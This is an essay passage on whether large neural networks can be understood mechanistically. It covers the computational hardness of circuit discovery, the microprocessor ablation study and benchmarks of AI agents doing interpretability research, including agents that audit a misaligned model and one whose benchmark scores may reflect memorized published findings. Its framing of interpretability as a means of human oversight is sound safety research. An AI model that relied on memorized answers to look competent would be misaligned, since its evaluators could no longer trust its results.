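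This shows that complexity doesn't rule out a theory, but it doesn't help explain circuits. Averages work well for a gas partly because its molecules are interchangeable. The attention heads in GPT-2 small have different functions, and an average over all of them would lose what an interpretability researcher wants to know. This also weakens the comparison with weather, because parts with distinct functions are easier to explain one at a time than molecules are.

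Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that single components can't be very informative, because models often keep most of their behavior even when researchers remove entire layers. But a model may keep its behavior after losing one layer because other layers do similar work, as the later MLP layers of GPT-2 small seem to, and that work may still be worth explaining. Their argument is reasonable as advice about where to start, and the largest laboratories have since moved partly in that direction. It rests on analogy and past disappointments when used to argue that a network can never be explained through its parts.

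### A terabyte of exceptions

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the most advanced models are too large for a short explanation to capture. Their weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph were enough, they say, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They cite a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago. Any short explanation must therefore leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

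The modular addition network supports part of this. Researchers can explain it in a few lines, and anyone with that explanation can do the addition without the network. People train large networks for tasks where they have no short formula.

The best reply distinguishes a theory of how a network learns and stores things from a list of what it has stored. Suppose a directory contains a million random ten-digit phone numbers in order of their owners' names. Recording the numbers takes at least about 4 megabytes, but a few sentences can explain how the directory works. Simon and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call for both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it. They want their theory to sacrifice detail for insight, so the length of the full list is not an objection to it. A paragraph is also a strange limit, because people understand many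 things that don't fit into one by describing them in levels and looking up details when they need them.

However, the understanding this reply describes is incomplete, and safety questions are often about single entries. Someone who knows how the directory is organized still has to read all of it to find out whether it contains a particular number. Similarly, even with a correct theory of storage, a person or program would have to search a model to find out whether it has learned one rare and harmful behavior.

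### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Searching has its own limits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation it takes to find a circuit by any method at all. One of their problems reads:

Given an MLP network M, an input x and a number u, find a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x).

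The circuit has to give the network's answer when every other neuron is off. A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets of neurons, so a computer that checked a billion sets per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Better methods may be much faster on a particular network, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that no method can solve every case in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size unless P equals NP, and most computer scientists expect that it doesn't.

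The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. If the circuit must match the network on every input instead of just one, even checking a proposed circuit becomes hard. Adolfi and colleagues found similar difficulties for ablation and patching, where the task is to find a small set of neurons that changes the output.

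Interpretability won't scale to large networks if it needs the smallest circuits and nobody can find them efficiently, but both conditions are open to doubt. A worst-case theorem proves that difficult networks exist, but training may rarely produce them. Engineers regularly solve large cases of other NP-complete problems, such as finding values that make a long logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input circuit problem into that one and use existing software to solve it. Researchers can also train networks that are easier to search, as Gao and colleagues did with weight-sparse transformers. But Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against ordinary trained networks having structure that makes circuits easier to find, because current search methods disagree with one another and often return circuits that don't behave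 like the network.

Researchers may not need the smallest circuit either. Adolfi and colleagues found an efficient way to get a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron it needs to work. If you switch off a network's neurons one by one in a fixed order, the network gives its answer with none off but not with all of them off, so at some point switching off one more neuron breaks it. You can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons.

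*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how much weaker this is. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The network combines all six with XOR. Equal values cancel under XOR, so the output is x₂.

| Guarantee | Example of a working circuit |
|---|---|
| Removing at least one of the components breaks it (quasi-minimal) | All six components |
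| Removing any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| No working circuit is smaller | Component 1 |

Components 1, 2 and 3 all look indispensable when a researcher removes them one at a time, but components 2 and 3 only cancel each other. The researcher might wrongly conclude that both serve a further purpose.

Hadad and colleagues also used software for verifying neural networks to find circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's across a continuous range of inputs. In their experiments on standard image networks, circuits from ordinary sampling-based methods could fail after a tiny change to the input. Ensuring that every component of a circuit matters may require a number of checks that grows with the square of the network's size, up to about a million for 1,000 components, and each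 check can be slow. So far the method can produce trustworthy circuits for modest networks, but language models are still far out of reach.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on something that people already understand. They ran the opening moments of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I era that has 3,510 transistors.

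The researchers disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game from doing so, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. Transistors carry out small logical operations that aren't specific to any game, though a careless researcher might conclude from these results that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. Statistical summaries of all the transistors correctly picked out the chip's clock signal but didn't explain how the chip processes information.

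Interpretability researchers also ablate components and look for the inputs that activate them. The argument is that if these methods fail on a few thousand transistors, they are very unlikely to work on billions of weights.

Full access to a network isn't enough to guarantee that we can understand it. Jonas and Kording knew the complete wiring of a simulated chip, recorded every transistor and could change anything in the simulation, but their analyses still didn't explain how the chip worked. This weakens the common argument that AI researchers are better placed than neuroscientists, who can record only some neurons and disturb them crudely, because they have every weight and can intervene as often as they like.

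Full access makes better experiments possible, and Jonas and Kording say which ones would have helped. They would have learned more from ablation if they could have controlled the chip's code exactly and made it repeat one operation. They could have searched for adders if they had had a theoretical reason to expect some, and they could have compared several processors. Interpretability researchers do versions of all three. Wang, Variengien and colleagues wrote sentences that differed only in the names they contained, Nanda and colleagues looked for sine waves once they suspected a Fourier algorithm, and others have retrained the same network dozens of times.

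Access alone doesn't provide a theory, though, and explanations of a language model are harder to check than explanations of the chip. People designed the 6502 with separate modules and can look up what each one does, but no such reference exists for a language model because nobody designed its parts. A label based only on the text that activates a neuron could be as misleading as a transistor's tuning to brightness.

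The study is strong evidence against trusting those methods by themselves. It can't show that a system is too complex to understand, because engineering students do understand this one. They learn it in levels, from registers and adders down to logic gates and transistors, and never need to think about all 3,510 transistors at once.

### Could AI agents do the work?

Even if people could understand every part of a large network, it may have too many parts for them to study. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time for each small circuit in their sparse models. AI agents can already run many of the same experiments, but they are better at proposing explanations than at testing them.

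In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits that implement known programs, so the correct role of each of the 163 components was known. For each component, an agent observed its activity, proposed a role for it and wrote code to test the proposal. The best score for choosing among five broad roles was 79%, while always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The best agent described the overall task correctly for 83% of the circuits. Detailed descriptions of the components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

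These circuits had fewer than two components on average, so they were easier than most of what researchers want to explain. The agents mostly failed at the testing stage, because of incomplete plans, faulty code or hypotheses they never resolved. Two language models graded the written answers, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade each time. On a sample, these grades agreed well with human judges' grades. In a more realistic test, on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

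In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten agents search a dictionary of 131,072 items for the one that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The agents wrote their own test sentences but were scored on a separate set they never saw. The best agent scored 92.9 on telling the concept apart from similar ones, close to the 98.9 for items that experts had chosen. The best score on steering the model toward the concept was only 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' items. Agents often designed a sensible comparison and then misread the result. More capable agents scored higher overall, so newer models will probably do better.

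Testing interpretability agents against published research can overstate their ability, because the underlying model may remember the findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuit analyses from the literature, where it seemed competitive with human experts. But when asked directly, Claude could list the heads in the GPT-2 circuit that finds Mary, and their roles, without any experiments. To test whether the agent was only remembering, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its performance dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it did use the evidence, though memory may have helped at lower levels of noise.

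The published answers were also imperfect. Earlier researchers had said that one head attends to the previous word, but it gave that word the most attention in only 42% of cases. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. In all five tasks tested, the agent grouped heads better than chance by this measure but, on average, worse than the experts. A simpler system that read a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well as the agent.

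Other systems choose their own hypotheses. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that draws on 13,000 interpretability studies, runs experiments, checks them and revises its ideas, while people set the goals. It investigated why models confuse facts with other people's beliefs. A model told that James thinks the World Cup final is in Los Angeles may give Los Angeles as the real location, or give the real location when asked what James thinks. In Pythia-1B, the system found that ablating one attention head cut accuracy on the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts remained at 71%. Ablating a few other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the person's belief to 100%.

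A head that is necessary for only one of two tasks resembles the Donkey Kong transistor. The evidence for "belief heads" is stronger than the evidence for such a transistor, because the two tasks use almost the same text and amplifying the right heads improved the model's answers. It would still be risky to conclude that the heads do nothing else. To test the system's reliability more generally, Wang and colleagues had it reproduce 16 published papers, and human experts and a language model graded the reproductions.

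If agents produce research faster than people can review it, agents will also have to do some of the reviewing. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built agents that examine a study's code and data as well as its text. These agents agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and raised 51 issues that the human reviewers had missed.

It is less clear that agents benefit from looking inside a model at all. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles gave interpretability agents no clear gains, and that agents can work from a model's behavior alone. But natural language autoencoders helped agents audit a misaligned model in Anthropic's own tests, so the benefit may depend on the tool.

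### An explanation no person can read

Suppose agents eventually produced a correct account of an entire language model that ran to millions of pages. Whether people would understand the model depends on what understanding requires. Jonas and Kording mention a standard from biology that you understand a system when you can fix it. People might meet that standard with the agents' help, since they could ask which weights cause a fault and have the agents change them. Adolfi and colleagues want an explanation to give both a short description and precise prediction or control. The account would not be short, so by their standard people could control the model without understanding it.

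In a middle case, a person might read a summary at any level, ask for more detail on any part and check that part with an experiment, but never take in the whole network. This is closer to how engineers know a processor, and it seems to count as human understanding as long as the summaries are accurate. The weakness is that agents would write the summaries, and testing explanations is the task they currently do worst.

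Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it, which would make human theories pointless. They expect major progress to come from people working with AI, not from AI alone. That forecast could be wrong, but their other reply doesn't depend on it. They argue that people can't oversee AI systems without some theory they can follow themselves, unless they are willing to let the systems oversee one another.
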